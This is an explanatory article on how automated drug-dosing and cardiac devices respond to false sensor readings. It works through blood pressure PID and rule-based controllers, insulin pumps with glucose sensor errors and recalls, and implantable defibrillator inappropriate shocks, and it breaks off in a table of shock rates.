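A controller needs some record of past errors to remove the remaining gap between the reading and the target. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* (Baykuziyev, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early blood pressure controller that had such a record in 1977. Jackson and colleagues used it to give nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, to a patient with dangerously high pressure. Every two seconds, the program compared the pressure with the target and set the infusion rate to a base rate plus an amount proportional to the error. It also moved the base rate up or down after each sample, so that over many samples the base rate drifted towards what this patient needed.

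A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller does this more systematically. Felippe and colleagues report that the major surgery and critical care studies they reviewed used PID control for norepinephrine, and insulin pumps use it too. For a drug that raises blood pressure, let *e* be the target minus the reading. The output *u*, which sets the pump rate, is

*u* = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂ ∫ *e* d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*.

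The first term is proportional to the current error. The second, the integral, adds up the error over time, so the dose keeps rising while the pressure stays below target, even if the patient responds weakly to the drug. The third, the derivative, depends on how fast the error is changing. If the pressure is rising quickly towards the target, this term reduces the dose to prevent overshoot. The three constants set how much each term counts.

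In their simulations, Sriram and colleagues used proportional, integral and derivative constants of 0.3, 0.014 and 0.01. Suppose the pressure is on target but a kinked line makes it read 20 mmHg too low for 20 seconds. The proportional term adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 units to the output and disappears when the reading recovers. The derivative term adds 0.2 for a second at the start and subtracts 0.2 at the end. The integral term grows by 0.28 every second and reaches 5.6.

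The 5.6 stays in the integral after the reading is correct again. The integral falls only while the pressure is above the target, and removing the 5.6 would take, for example, 80 seconds at 5 mmHg above it. A brief false reading therefore causes a longer period of truly high pressure, although a single bad second would add only 0.28.

A larger *K*₁ brings the pressure to the target sooner but can make it overshoot. The best constants also depend on the drug and the delays in the equipment, so a controller that is stable with one monitor and pump may become unstable with others. Sriram and colleagues chose their constants partly by trial and error, then tested PID control in anaesthetised pigs. With clevidipine, which lowers blood pressure, the pressure was within 5 mmHg of the target 93.8% of the time. With norepinephrine, it was within that range 56.9% of the time and never settled in any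 run. The pigs were undergoing surgery at the same time, which complicates the comparison, but a controller that performs well in simulation may still perform poorly in a living body.

### A biased reading in a PID loop

Because of the integral term, a lasting bias in the readings shifts the patient's true pressure by the full size of the bias, as happened when the transducer slipped below the heart. If someone instead raises the transducer 20 cm above the heart, every reading is about 15 mmHg too low, and a loop with a target of 70 mmHg holds the true pressure near 85 mmHg.

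The only visible sign may be a higher dose than this patient should need, but a sicker patient would also need a higher dose. An error in the other direction holds the pressure too low. Baykuziyev and colleagues cite research that links even one minute below 55 to 65 mmHg during surgery with a higher risk of poor outcomes.

Clots and air bubbles can also distort the reading. In an early experiment that Baykuziyev and colleagues describe, Fukui and colleagues used a machine to control blood pressure in six dogs by adjusting halothane, an anaesthetic gas that lowers it. They warned that a clot in the arterial line could produce a falsely low reading, which would make the machine cut the anaesthetic. A falsely high reading could lead it to deliver a very high concentration.

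A partial blockage, such as an air bubble or soft clot, flattens the pressure wave and lowers the systolic reading much more than the mean. *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion* reports that twelve surgical patients spent a median of 92.4% of the operation within 10% of a systolic target of 130 mmHg. The study had no comparison group. But that loop would give more unnecessary drug in response to a flattened wave than one that controlled the mean.

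### Integral wind-up

A dropout is especially troublesome for a PID controller if the program keeps using the last reading. Suppose the last reading was 20 mmHg below target, the program uses it for two minutes, and the pump's maximum rate corresponds to an output of 10. With Sriram's constants and an integral that starts at zero, the integral term reaches 0.014 × 20 × 120 = 33.6, more than three times the pump's maximum.

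Suppose the true pressure is 10 mmHg above target when the signal returns. The proportional term is now −3, but the total is still about 30, so the pump stays at its maximum. If the pressure stays 10 mmHg above target, the integral falls by only 0.14 a second, and the pump runs at full speed for almost two and a half more minutes, a problem engineers call integral wind-up.

Wind-up can also happen when the readings are accurate. If a patient is bleeding heavily, the pump may reach its limit while the pressure is still low, and the integral keeps growing even though the pump can't give more. The same can happen if the pump never receives the controller's commands. Felippe and colleagues found communication failures between controller and pump in two studies.

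The usual remedy, anti-windup, stops the integral growing when the pump is at its limit. In the example, the output reaches 10 after about 14 seconds, when the proportional term is 6 and the integral is 4. If the integral stops there and the signal returns with the pressure 10 mmHg too high, the output immediately falls to 1. The patient has still received the maximum dose for most of the two minutes, so the controller also needs a rule for missing readings. Freezing the integral as soon as the signal disappears would limit the output further, but the pump would still be dosing based on an old value.

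Anti-windup doesn't correct the error from the transducer at the wrong height. The readings keep arriving and the pump may be far from its limit, so the integral works as designed. Limits on how quickly the dose can change don't correct a lasting bias either. They reduce the effect of a spike but also slow the response when blood pressure really collapses.

### Rules that imitate a clinician

Rule-based controllers use conditions like those a clinician might follow. *Closed-loop double-vasopressor automated system vs manual bolus vasopressor to treat hypotension* (Sng, Tan and Sia, 2014) tested one that chose between two drugs. When systolic pressure fell below 90% of baseline, the controller gave 50 micrograms of phenylephrine. If the heart rate was also below 60 beats per minute, it instead gave 4 mg of ephedrine, which raises both blood pressure and heart rate. It could repeat the dose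 every 30 seconds.

With a baseline of 120 mmHg, the threshold is 108. One false reading below 108 causes one unnecessary dose, however low the reading is, and a false reading that lasts a minute may cause two or three. If the sensor consistently reads 15 mmHg too low, the controller treats the woman for low blood pressure whenever her true pressure is below 123, including when it is at her normal 120. During a dropout, a program that keeps the last reading may keep giving doses every 30 seconds, while one that requires a new reading gives none.

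Measuring her heart rate as well may not protect her. Suppose the pressure reading is falsely low and the phenylephrine pushes her true pressure too high, so her heart slows by reflex to 55. An anaesthetist might take the slow heart rate as a clue that the pressure reading is false. Under the two-drug rule, the controller would switch to ephedrine, which would raise her pressure further. The designers of the proportional program chose a different response to a slow heart rate, so the same rate would bring that program closer to stopping the drug.

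### When a more elaborate controller does worse

The Singapore team later developed ADIVA, an "advanced" version of this system that also followed the trend in blood pressure. Tan, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) compared it with the simpler original, DIVA, in a randomised trial reported in *Evaluating an advanced double intravenous vasopressor automated system to treat hypotension*. They analysed data from 94 women, 46 with ADIVA and 48 with DIVA, using a finger cuff to measure blood pressure continuously.

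ADIVA calculated the slope of the pressure over the ten seconds before each dose. If the pressure was falling, the pump gave the dose in 4.5 to 13.5 seconds, and if it was rising, the pump took 30 seconds. DIVA always took 30 seconds. Varying the speed was reasonable because a rapid dose might stop a fall sooner and a slow one might avoid overshoot.

ADIVA controlled blood pressure less well than DIVA. Its median absolute error was 13.1%, against 9.5% for DIVA. Its wobble, which measures how far the readings fluctuate around a patient's own typical error, was 8.3%, against 6.3% for DIVA. With ADIVA, 74.2% of readings were between 80% and 120% of baseline, compared with 84.9% for DIVA. About four in five women in each group had at least one episode of low blood pressure, with no significant difference between the groups.

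Felippe and colleagues see this as noise amplification. A rate of change is harder to measure than a level because subtracting two noisy readings combines their errors. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 4.2 mmHg. A true fall of 10 mmHg in a minute changes the pressure by only 0.17 mmHg between readings a second apart, so the noise is about 25 times the signal.

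Fitting a line through more readings helps, but not always enough. With ten readings a second apart and the same noise, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 0.33 mmHg per second, still twice the true slope. The line would slope upwards about 31% of the time even though the pressure was falling, and a controller that used it to choose the speed of a dose would choose wrongly that often. This calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate ADIVA's error rate, because real finger-cuff noise is more complex and ADIVA averaged its readings.

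The trial can't show that the trend calculation was to blame, because ADIVA differed from DIVA in two other ways. It began giving small doses at 110% of baseline instead of 100%, and it gave larger doses when pressure fell below 80%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the early doses and the rapid injections may have increased the fluctuations. They also note that brief falls could go untreated while the system was injecting a dose or pausing for ten seconds afterward. Separating these explanations would require a trial that changed one feature at a time.

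The reported umbilical artery pH is weak evidence in favour of ADIVA. It was significantly higher in the ADIVA group, which would suggest less acid in the babies' blood, but the means were 6.9 and 5.8. A mean of 5.8 is not believable for babies with normal scores at birth, and a standard deviation of 3.0 suggests that some missing values were entered as zeros.

The trial may also have had a lasting bias in both groups, because Tan and colleagues measured each woman's baseline with an arm cuff on the ward but used finger-cuff readings to control her pressure. If the finger cuff consistently read 8 mmHg lower than the arm cuff, the controller would treat a normal pressure as 8 mmHg below baseline.

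More complex controllers can also adjust to the individual patient. Avital and colleagues describe adaptive systems that account for the patient's response to earlier doses. These systems can correct for a weak response, but a false reading may then affect later doses as well as the current one. If a drifting sensor hides the drug's effect, the controller may treat the patient as resistant and give larger doses.

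### How closed loops compare with manual control

These weaknesses matter less because manual control is often poor. Felippe and colleagues cite observational data in which patients on norepinephrine were outside their target range about half the time. In a study that Sriram and colleagues cite, intensive care nurses with detailed dosing instructions took a median of 32 minutes to reach the blood pressure goal.

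*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials with 215 patients, leaving out caesarean sections. Closed loops increased the share of time in the target range by 33.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.4 to 47.5) and reduced time with low blood pressure by 18.2 points (7.5 to 29.0). The researchers rated the certainty of both results as moderate.

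How much a controller improves on manual control depends on how closely the clinicians in the comparison manage the patient. In a trial of 212 women, the proportional phenylephrine rule kept 97% of readings within 20% of baseline, and staff following a strict on–off rule kept 95% within that range. The staff had to intervene ten times per patient, compared with twice when the controller was used. In a pig experiment that Baykuziyev and colleagues describe, doctors had only to control blood pressure, and the automated system's advantage in precision was not statistically significant. Some of a closed loop's benefit therefore comes from constant monitoring, which clinicians on a busy ward can't provide.

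Trials have not yet proven that better blood pressure control benefits patients. The combined risk ratio for major adverse events was 0.73, but the confidence interval was 0.15 to 3.44, which is compatible with a large reduction or a large increase in risk. Most of the trials followed treatment only during an operation or for two to four hours afterwards.

The trials are also too small to measure the risk from uncommon sensor faults. Only 106 of the 215 patients had closed-loop treatment. If a particular fault harmed none of them, the true rate of harm from it could still be as high as about 3%. The trials' main measure can also miss a biased sensor. If the same misplaced transducer guides the controller and supplies the trial's data, a patient whose true pressure is 85 can be recorded as being on a target of 70.

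## Insulin pumps and false glucose readings

Automated insulin delivery is the most widely used closed loop outside hospitals. Most of its users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body stops making insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into cells. Without enough insulin, glucose rises over several hours and acids can build up in the blood, a dangerous condition called ketoacidosis. Too much insulin can leave a person unconscious. Unlike a blood pressure loop, which runs with hospital staff nearby, an insulin pump often changes the dose while its user is asleep and nobody else is watching.

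The sensor sits under the skin, the controller runs in the pump or on a phone, and the pump delivers insulin through a short tube into the tissue. Many of these systems are "hybrid" closed loops, which rely on the user to enter when and how much they eat.

### How the sensor estimates blood glucose

The sensor's tip sits in the fluid between cells, not in a blood vessel. In Medtronic and Dexcom sensors, two of the main brands, an enzyme on the tip reacts with glucose and produces hydrogen peroxide. A voltage then breaks down the peroxide, which releases electrons. More glucose produces a larger current, which software converts into an estimate of blood glucose.

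Glucose takes time to pass from the blood into the fluid under the skin, where the sensor measures it. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) puts this lag at about 5 to 10 minutes and adds another 5 to 10 for delays such as noise filtering. Suppose a person's glucose is falling by 0.1 mmol/L a minute during exercise and the total delay is 15 minutes. The sensor then reads 1.5 mmol/L too high, so a true value of 4.0, near the bottom of the healthy range, appears as 5.5.

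Glucose readings are approximate even when the sensor has no fault. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016) cite home comparisons in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* in which one sensor differed from blood measurements by an average of 12% and another by 20%. They considered an average error of about 12% acceptable for a closed loop but were more worried about occasional large errors. They also noted that sensors are less accurate when glucose is low. At a true glucose of 5 mmol/L, a 12% error is 0.6 mmol/L, while a 40% error, their threshold for a large one, is 2.0 mmol/L.

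### How the controller chooses a dose

Insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly. Its effect peaks after roughly 75 to 90 minutes and can last up to eight hours, and the pump can't take any of it back. The controller therefore has to count "insulin on board", the insulin it has already given that has not yet acted. A simple rule for a correction dose is

dose = (reading − target) / *S* − insulin on board,

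where *S* is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin eventually causes. Suppose *S* is 2.5 mmol/L, the target is 6 and the reading is 11. The rule gives 2 units. Five minutes later the reading is still about 11, but nearly all of those 2 units are on board, so the next dose is close to zero. A program that ignored insulin on board would give 2 units every five minutes, or 24 in an hour.

Counting insulin on board doesn't help if the first reading was false. If the true glucose was 6 mmol/L and the sensor showed 11, those same 2 units would eventually bring it down to 1, which is life-threatening. Under this rule, the error lowers the patient's glucose by its full amount. Controllers usually spread a correction over time so that they can adjust it using later readings, but those readings won't correct the dose if the error persists.

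Some insulin pumps use the PID method common in blood pressure loops. Others use model predictive control, in which the program predicts glucose levels over the next few hours under different doses. It chooses the dose with the best predicted result, delivers only the first part and repeats the calculation when a new reading arrives. Bequette and colleagues' version treats low glucose as a greater risk than high glucose and allows for uncertainty in its predictions. Tandem Diabetes Care, a pump manufacturer, says its Control-IQ+ software uses predicted glucose to raise, lower or suspend basal insulin, the steady background supply. It can also add correction doses.

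Prediction partly makes up for the sensor's lag, because the program can respond to falling glucose before the reading gets very low. But prediction also makes the dose depend on the trend, so a false trend can be as harmful as a false value. Bequette and colleagues acknowledge that their core algorithm assumes the hardware is working correctly, and they use separate programs to look for faults.

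### Pressure on the sensor during sleep

If a person rolls onto the sensor, the pressure can make it read falsely low. Blauw and colleagues say this usually lasts 15 to 30 minutes and happens mainly at night. The controller responds by reducing or stopping the insulin, which would be correct if the reading were accurate.

A suspension usually withholds little insulin. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, a 30-minute suspension withholds half a unit. If one unit lowers glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, that would leave it about 1.25 mmol/L higher. But when the person rolls off the sensor, the reading climbs steeply back to the true value. Bequette and colleagues warn that a controller could respond to this rise as if it were a meal and give too much insulin. That would be a larger error than the suspension, because a big meal can require 15 units at once. Systems that dose for unannounced meals are more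 prone to this error.

Their group wrote a program to recognise these events, partly by looking for falls in glucose too fast to be physiological. It detected 88% of them over 1,125 nights of home use. That rate alone doesn't show that the program is safe, because the program could also dismiss a true low, which is the more dangerous mistake at night.

Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, describes a 10-year-old boy who used a FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor with the CamAPS FX hybrid closed-loop system. When pressure on the sensor made it read falsely low, the system cut his insulin, and his glucose often rebounded. Over 14 days, his carers gave 18 manual correction doses and had to intervene on 12 nights. They often watched him for 90 to 120 minutes after a correction because automatic delivery had resumed by then and could add to the manual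 dose.

Altnickel describes only one child and presents the pattern as a hypothesis. The boy had 14 glucose episodes below 3.9 mmol/L and 12 above 13.9, but Altnickel doesn't separate the true lows from those caused by pressure on the sensor. His carers also had difficulty telling them apart at three in the morning, and they couldn't rely on him to feel a true low because he had reduced awareness of low glucose.

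### Paracetamol and hydroxyurea

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) reacts easily at the sensor's electrode. The reaction adds to the current, so the software overestimates glucose. The error varies greatly between sensors. After a 1-gram tablet dose, readings rose by about 1.2 mmol/L on an older Medtronic sensor and 1.7 on the Dexcom G4. On the newer Dexcom G6, the average error was less than 0.2.

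*Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (Matsuyama, Meiri and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger errors in a 7-year-old boy recovering from an appendix operation. He had a MiniMed 780G pump with a Guardian 4 sensor and received intravenous paracetamol every six hours. An hour after the first dose, his sensor read 9.5 mmol/L while a meter read 5.3. Sensor readings peaked about half an hour after each dose, when they were an estimated 3.1 to 6.3 mmol/L too high. The researchers suggest that giving the drug intravenously contributed to the errors, because this produces about twice the blood concentration of an oral dose.

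The pump's target was 6.7 mmol/L. A full correction for the reading of 9.5 would have taken the boy's true glucose from 5.3 to just under 2.5. The error was larger when his true glucose was lower, which is when extra insulin would have been most dangerous.

The staff expected paracetamol to interfere with the child's glucose sensor, so they switched his insulin pump to manual mode before it could respond to the false readings. They checked his glucose with a meter and turned automation back on once the sensor and meter readings agreed more closely. He had no hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose). A clinician who knows about the drug can predict the false reading, but the pump's controller can't unless someone enters that information. Matsuyama and colleagues studied six doses in one child and estimated the peak errors by assuming that his blood glucose changed in a straight line between measurements,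 so the exact size of those errors is uncertain.

Hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some blood cancers, can also make these sensors read falsely high. *Real-World Accuracy of a Continuous Glucose Monitoring System after Radiologic Exposure* compared sensor and meter readings in patients who usually took the drug between 9 and 11 a.m. The study used only readings from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. to avoid the drug's effect on the sensor. A person who takes hydroxyurea every day can't easily use the hospital's solution for paracetamol, because manual mode might have to stay on for much of the day. A different sensor or ordinary meter tests would be more practical.

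### Calibration errors

Some sensors need calibration against a finger-prick measurement. If the sensor's current is proportional to glucose, the software only has to find the right multiplier, but an error in it affects every later reading.

Suppose a person with a true glucose of 6 mmol/L has sugar on her finger and the meter shows 9. The software raises the multiplier by half. When her true glucose is 4, the sensor now reads 6, so a controller with a target of 6 will hold her at 4. A falsely low finger-prick reading would instead lead to too little insulin.

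Even an accurate finger-prick can cause a calibration error if glucose is changing quickly. A patient's blood glucose might have reached 8 mmol/L while the fluid around the sensor is still at 6.5. If the software raises the sensor reading to match the finger-prick, later readings will be about 23% too high.

Blauw and colleagues recommend calibrating only when glucose is normal and steady, and only if the meter and sensor disagree by more than their usual errors. If they disagree, the user should take a second or third finger-prick before changing anything. Manufacturers now calibrate many sensors in the factory. This spares users calibration mistakes, but a fault on a production line can then affect thousands of people at once.

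### When the insulin does not arrive

A failed infusion site causes errors even when the glucose sensor reads correctly. If the tube under the skin bends, leaks or comes out, the pump may record insulin that the patient never absorbed.

Suppose a tube comes loose at night and the pump pushes out 4 units over the next two hours, which leak instead of entering the body. The controller might calculate that 3 of those units are still active and will lower glucose by 7.5 mmol/L. It therefore gives less insulin than it otherwise would for the high reading, and that insulin leaks out too. After someone replaces the tube, the controller may still reduce doses because it is counting the insulin that leaked.

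In *Real-time Detection of Infusion Site Failures in a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (2018), Howsmon, Baysal and colleagues tested a program that looks for signs that insulin isn't having its expected effect. Nineteen people used it with a closed loop for two weeks, and some kept the same infusion set in for up to seven days instead of the usual three. The program detected 88% of 25 failures and gave 0.22 false alarms per person per day.

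Because failures are uncommon, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If everyone completed the two weeks, there were about 59 false alarms and 22 correct ones, so nearly three in four alarms were false. Users might still accept one unnecessary check every four or five days to avoid ketoacidosis. The researchers also wanted alarms because people who rely on automation may be slower to act when a device fails.

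Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pumps, corrected a fault of this kind in 2026. Some of its pods, small pumps that stick to the skin, had a tear in the tube that could let insulin leak out. The correction covered about 7 million pods, including models without automated dosing. Insulet had received 24 reports of serious events and no reports of deaths. It stressed that the fault did not affect glucose readings, which means checking the sensor would not have found the problem.

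The opposite error, in which the pump detects a blockage although insulin is flowing normally, has led to far more reports. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a November summary of the agency's notice, certain Tandem Mobi pumps gave false blockage alarms and, as a safety measure, suspended insulin until the user responded. The false reading concerned the pump rather than the patient. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026.

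### The 2019 overdose

In 2019, the FDA warned about an insulin overdose in a patient who was using devices it had not authorised. Health Data Management's *FDA issues warning about use of diabetes management devices* quotes the agency's account. An unauthorised device received the signal from the patient's authorised glucose sensor and used its own algorithm to convert the signal into glucose values. These went to an automated dosing system, also unauthorised, which gave too much insulin in response to repeated false high values. The patient needed medical treatment.

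The FDA could not tell which part had failed. The conversion algorithm may have produced inaccurate values, or the dosing software may have misread the signal. Either way, the patient would see only a high glucose reading and the pump responding to it. The agency noted that nobody had thoroughly tested whether the devices worked together.

The FDA's notice is clear evidence that false glucose values can lead an automated system to overdose someone. As a single report, it can't show how often this happens or whether home-built systems cause more overdoses than authorised ones.

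Authorised systems have had related software faults. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a fault in Control-IQ+ that could occur after a pump lost contact with its sensor. If glucose was above about 14 mmol/L at the start or end of the gap in readings, the software could miscalculate the trend across the gap and give too much or too little insulin, even if the readings on both sides were accurate. The recall covered only 85 pumps, and Tandem told their users to turn the automation off.

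A later, more widespread defect could cause Tandem pumps to give an unexpected automatic correction dose when paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor. RegDataLab (2025), which republishes FDA recall records, lists 122,958 affected pumps. Testing devices together before sale reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

The largest recent harm from false glucose readings involves a sensor that many people use without a pump. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read falsely low. It traced the fault to one production line, which had supplied about 3 million sensors in the United States. Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of severe events potentially associated with the fault, 57 of them in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, none in the United States.

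FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries as of 7 January 2026, with deaths unchanged at seven. Some of the 124 additional injury reports may describe injuries that happened before the announcement, since publicity can prompt people to report older events.

Both notices describe people acting on the readings. Someone who sees a falsely low value may eat unneeded carbohydrates, or skip or delay insulin. Neither Abbott nor FDA stated whether any of the injured people used an automated pump. FDA's instructions tell users of connected insulin devices how to find the sensor's serial number, so some affected sensors may well have been connected to such a pump, but the figures are not evidence of harm from automated dosing.

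Press accounts also focus on patients and do not mention pumps. Slovenske novice's *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!*, which relays reporting by NBC News, describes a 71-year-old woman who went to an emergency department several times because her sensor warned of low glucose. A finger-prick test there showed that her glucose was normal. The article also describes a lawsuit by a son who blames the readings for the death of his father, who had type 2 diabetes.

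A pump connected to one of these sensors could have withheld insulin, and the harm to the user would depend on the type of error. If the sensor always read 3 mmol/L too low, a loop with a target of 6 would hold true glucose near 9, which is undesirable but not an emergency. If the sensor showed half the true value, true glucose would settle near 12. If the reading stayed at 3 regardless of the patient's true glucose, the pump could withhold basal insulin until someone replaced the sensor, creating a real danger of ketoacidosis.

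The user can make the pump's error worse. A falsely low reading may set off an alarm, and the natural response is to eat sugar, which raises the user's glucose while the pump is withholding the insulin that would bring it down. Neither the user nor the pump is a check on the other here, because both depend on the same reading.

An earlier Libre 3 recall involved falsely high readings and two reported injuries (American College of Physicians, 2024). In a loop, falsely high readings are more dangerous in the short term than falsely low ones, because extra insulin can cause severe hypoglycaemia within hours.

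The FDA and Abbott advise users to check with a blood glucose meter when readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. This advice won't help someone who is asleep or no longer feels the symptoms of low glucose, and mildly high glucose may cause no symptoms.

### How the harms compare with the benefits

Injury reports can't show whether automated delivery is safer than manual treatment. They don't include the number of people at risk, many events go unreported, and people who inject insulin themselves also make serious mistakes. Someone managing type 1 diabetes by hand has to choose a dose at least four times a day, often from an uncertain estimate of the carbohydrate in a meal.

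There is good evidence that automation improves everyday glucose control. Altnickel cites a 12-week randomised trial and a study of everyday use in young people, both of which showed better control with hybrid closed loops. The boy with the pressure-induced lows also spent a high proportion of his time in the recommended range, despite the work at night.

The sensor has the clearest benefit in reducing severe hypoglycaemia. The review *Hypoglycemia Unawareness* reports that adults had significantly fewer severe episodes within six months of starting to use continuous sensors. This result does not isolate the effect of automatic dosing. People may also start using a sensor after a bad episode, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

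Severe episodes are hard to study in trials because they are uncommon. Suppose one person in ten has an episode each year (an invented figure). In a 12-week trial with 100 people using a closed loop, there would be about two episodes on average if automation had no benefit, and one if it halved the risk. Nobody could distinguish a difference that small from chance.

Better control can also leave less room for sensor errors. Blauw and colleagues note that people often keep their glucose slightly high to avoid lows, especially before going to sleep, and that a closed loop can aim for lower values. If a sensor reads 3 mmol/L too high, a loop with a target of 8 holds the true value at a harmless 5, while a loop with a target of 6 holds it at 3. Lower targets are still worthwhile because they reduce the long-term damage from high glucose, but they may require a more accurate sensor.

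### The limits built into pumps

Blauw and colleagues recommended most of the usual safeguards in 2016, before any fully automated system was on the market. They wanted a separate safety program to inspect each dose and block or reduce unsafe ones, and a limit on insulin for each period. They also wanted the pump to confirm how much insulin it had delivered, so that the controller could calculate insulin on board correctly.

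Like the cap on the phenylephrine pumps, a maximum dose only slows the harm from a lasting false high reading. Suppose the basal rate is 1 unit an hour and the controller can at most double it. A false high reading can then add up to 1 unit an hour. If the patient responds as in the earlier examples, each extra unit would eventually lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, so three hours of extra insulin would be enough to lower it by 7.5 mmol/L.

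A false low reading has no equivalent limit unless the designers add one, because the pump can reduce insulin all the way to zero. The designers could restrict how long the pump suspends insulin, but restarting insulin would be dangerous if the low reading were real.

When readings are missing, Blauw and colleagues recommend that a controller tolerate a gap of about 10 to 20 minutes, then return to the patient's preset basal rate and sound an alarm. Tandem's pumps also return to preset rates when the user turns Control-IQ+ off. Preset insulin is a reasonable fallback because it is based on the patient's normal needs rather than on the suspect sensor. But a sensor that keeps sending plausible false values won't trigger the switch to preset rates, because no readings are missing.

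Some of the experimental systems that Blauw and colleagues reviewed used two sensors. A second sensor elsewhere on the body could reveal a false low reading caused by pressure, because the person is unlikely to be lying on both. It would help much less with errors caused by paracetamol, which reaches both sensors through the blood, or by a manufacturing fault if both sensors came from the same production line.

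Many of these safeguards depend on someone hearing an alarm and responding to it. Newer systems often send alarms through a phone. The FDA has received reports of alerts that never arrived or that users didn't hear, although they thought they had set up their phones correctly. The agency warned that some of these missed alerts may have contributed to severe hypoglycaemia or dangerously high glucose.

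## Defibrillators, anaesthesia and oxygen control

Insulin acts slowly enough that there is often time to notice a false glucose reading. An implanted defibrillator has only seconds to shock a heart that has stopped pumping, and the shock can't be undone if the signal was false. Machines that control anaesthesia and oxygen have a little longer, but they also have to act before anyone could send a second sample to a laboratory.

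### How a defibrillator counts heartbeats

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) has a generator under the skin of the chest and, in most models, a lead, an insulated wire that runs through a vein into the right ventricle, one of the heart's two lower chambers. The device treats two dangerous rhythms. In ventricular tachycardia (VT), the ventricles beat too fast, sometimes for a few seconds and sometimes until the patient collapses. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), they quiver and pump almost no blood, and the patient usually dies without a shock. For VT, the device often first tries antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, rapid electrical pulses that can interrupt the rhythm.

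An ordinary ICD picks up the electrical signal at the tip of the lead, counts each deflection above a set voltage as a heartbeat and measures the interval between beats. It does not measure whether blood is flowing. *Sensing and detection performance of the novel, small-diameter OmniaSecure defibrillation lead* (Sanders, Mason and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard setting for one manufacturer's devices, which detect VF when 30 of the last 40 intervals are 320 milliseconds or shorter, a rate of about 188 beats a minute or more. At 300 beats a minute, 30 intervals take six seconds. The rule allows ten longer intervals because the signal in VF varies in size and the device misses some of it.

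Normal heartbeats averaged about 10 millivolts in their trial, but the most sensitive setting counts anything above 0.3 millivolts. The threshold has to be low because the signals in VF can be very small. But a low threshold also picks up signals other than ventricular beats, such as the T wave, which the heart produces as it recovers after each beat. If the device counts both the beat and the T wave, it measures a heart rate of 100 beats a minute as 200.

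Most devices also check whether a fast rhythm comes from the ventricles or from the atria, the upper chambers. According to *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!*, they check whether the rate jumped suddenly, whether the intervals are regular and whether the signal has the same shape as the patient's normal beat. A device that shocks a patient for an atrial rhythm has counted the beats correctly but misinterpreted them. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* lists such rhythms as the most common cause of inappropriate shocks, so better measurement alone would not prevent most of these shocks.

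### What noise looks like on the trace

When the wire inside a lead breaks, the ends can move against each other and produce bursts of electrical noise. If the noise peaks are 150 milliseconds apart, the device counts 400 beats a minute and reaches its 30 short intervals in four and a half seconds, even though the patient may be sitting comfortably with a pulse of 70.

A cardiologist reading the stored trace can compare two channels. The near-field channel records signals close to the lead's tip, while the far-field channel records between the shock coil and the generator and picks up much more of the heart. A fractured lead typically produces rapid, chaotic peaks on the near-field channel and ordinary heartbeats on the far-field channel. *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate* describes 422 failures of one widely used lead. Noise was the sign of failure in 267 patients, and in 90%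 of them it appeared on the near-field channel. Eighty-five patients received inappropriate shocks.

Electrical noise from outside the body usually appears on both channels. *Multiple inappropriate implantable cardiac defibrillator therapies in rapid succession* describes a man who felt a jolt while plugging in his phone. His trace showed peaks on both channels that were too rapid for any ventricular rhythm, and the lead's impedance, which tends to rise after a fracture, was not high. His doctors therefore suspected an outside source and asked what he had been doing. He told them about the phone and said he had used a nerve-stimulation machine on his feet for the first time a few minutes earlier.

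*Inappropriate ICD Shocks for Inappropriate Reasons* shows the trace of a swimmer whose device detected alternating current leaking into the water and gave her a 30-joule shock. The noise continued afterwards and began to fade only as she swam away from the leak. A device can classify noise that continues after a shock as VF that has resisted treatment, so one fault may lead to a series of shocks.

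Noise can also cause the opposite problem in patients who rely on their ICD for pacing. If the device mistakes noise for heartbeats, it stops pacing, and the patient may faint. *Dealing with RV‐oversensing* describes a case of outside interference in which doctors raised the sensing threshold used for pacing above the size of the noise. They left the separate threshold for detecting dangerous rhythms low, because raising it might have made the device miss VF.

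A cardiologist might not have prevented these shocks. Cardiologists read the traces afterwards, when they had as much time as they needed and could question the patient. When both channels are noisy, they might not be able to see the underlying rhythm. The most useful evidence was often that the patient was awake and talking, which an ordinary ICD cannot detect.

A sensor for blood flow could supply some of the missing information. *Quantification of Electromechanical Coupling to Prevent Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* tested a sensor that measures flow by shining a laser on the skin. The researchers used it on 50 patients while doctors induced VF during implantation, and simulated a broken lead and T-wave counting for each patient. Movement can look like blood flow, which could make a device withhold a necessary shock. Of three ways to process the signal, only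 the one that detected flow in time with the electrical beats clearly separated a normal rhythm from VF.

### Inappropriate shocks then and now

Inappropriate shocks have become less common with standard leads, though the figures come from different kinds of patients and devices. *Long-Term Complications* cites an early study of 1,544 patients in which 18% had received at least one within five years. Newer devices have a wide range of results:

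| Study | Type of device | First year | Longer follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADIT II | Lead in a vein | Not given | 13% at 2 years |
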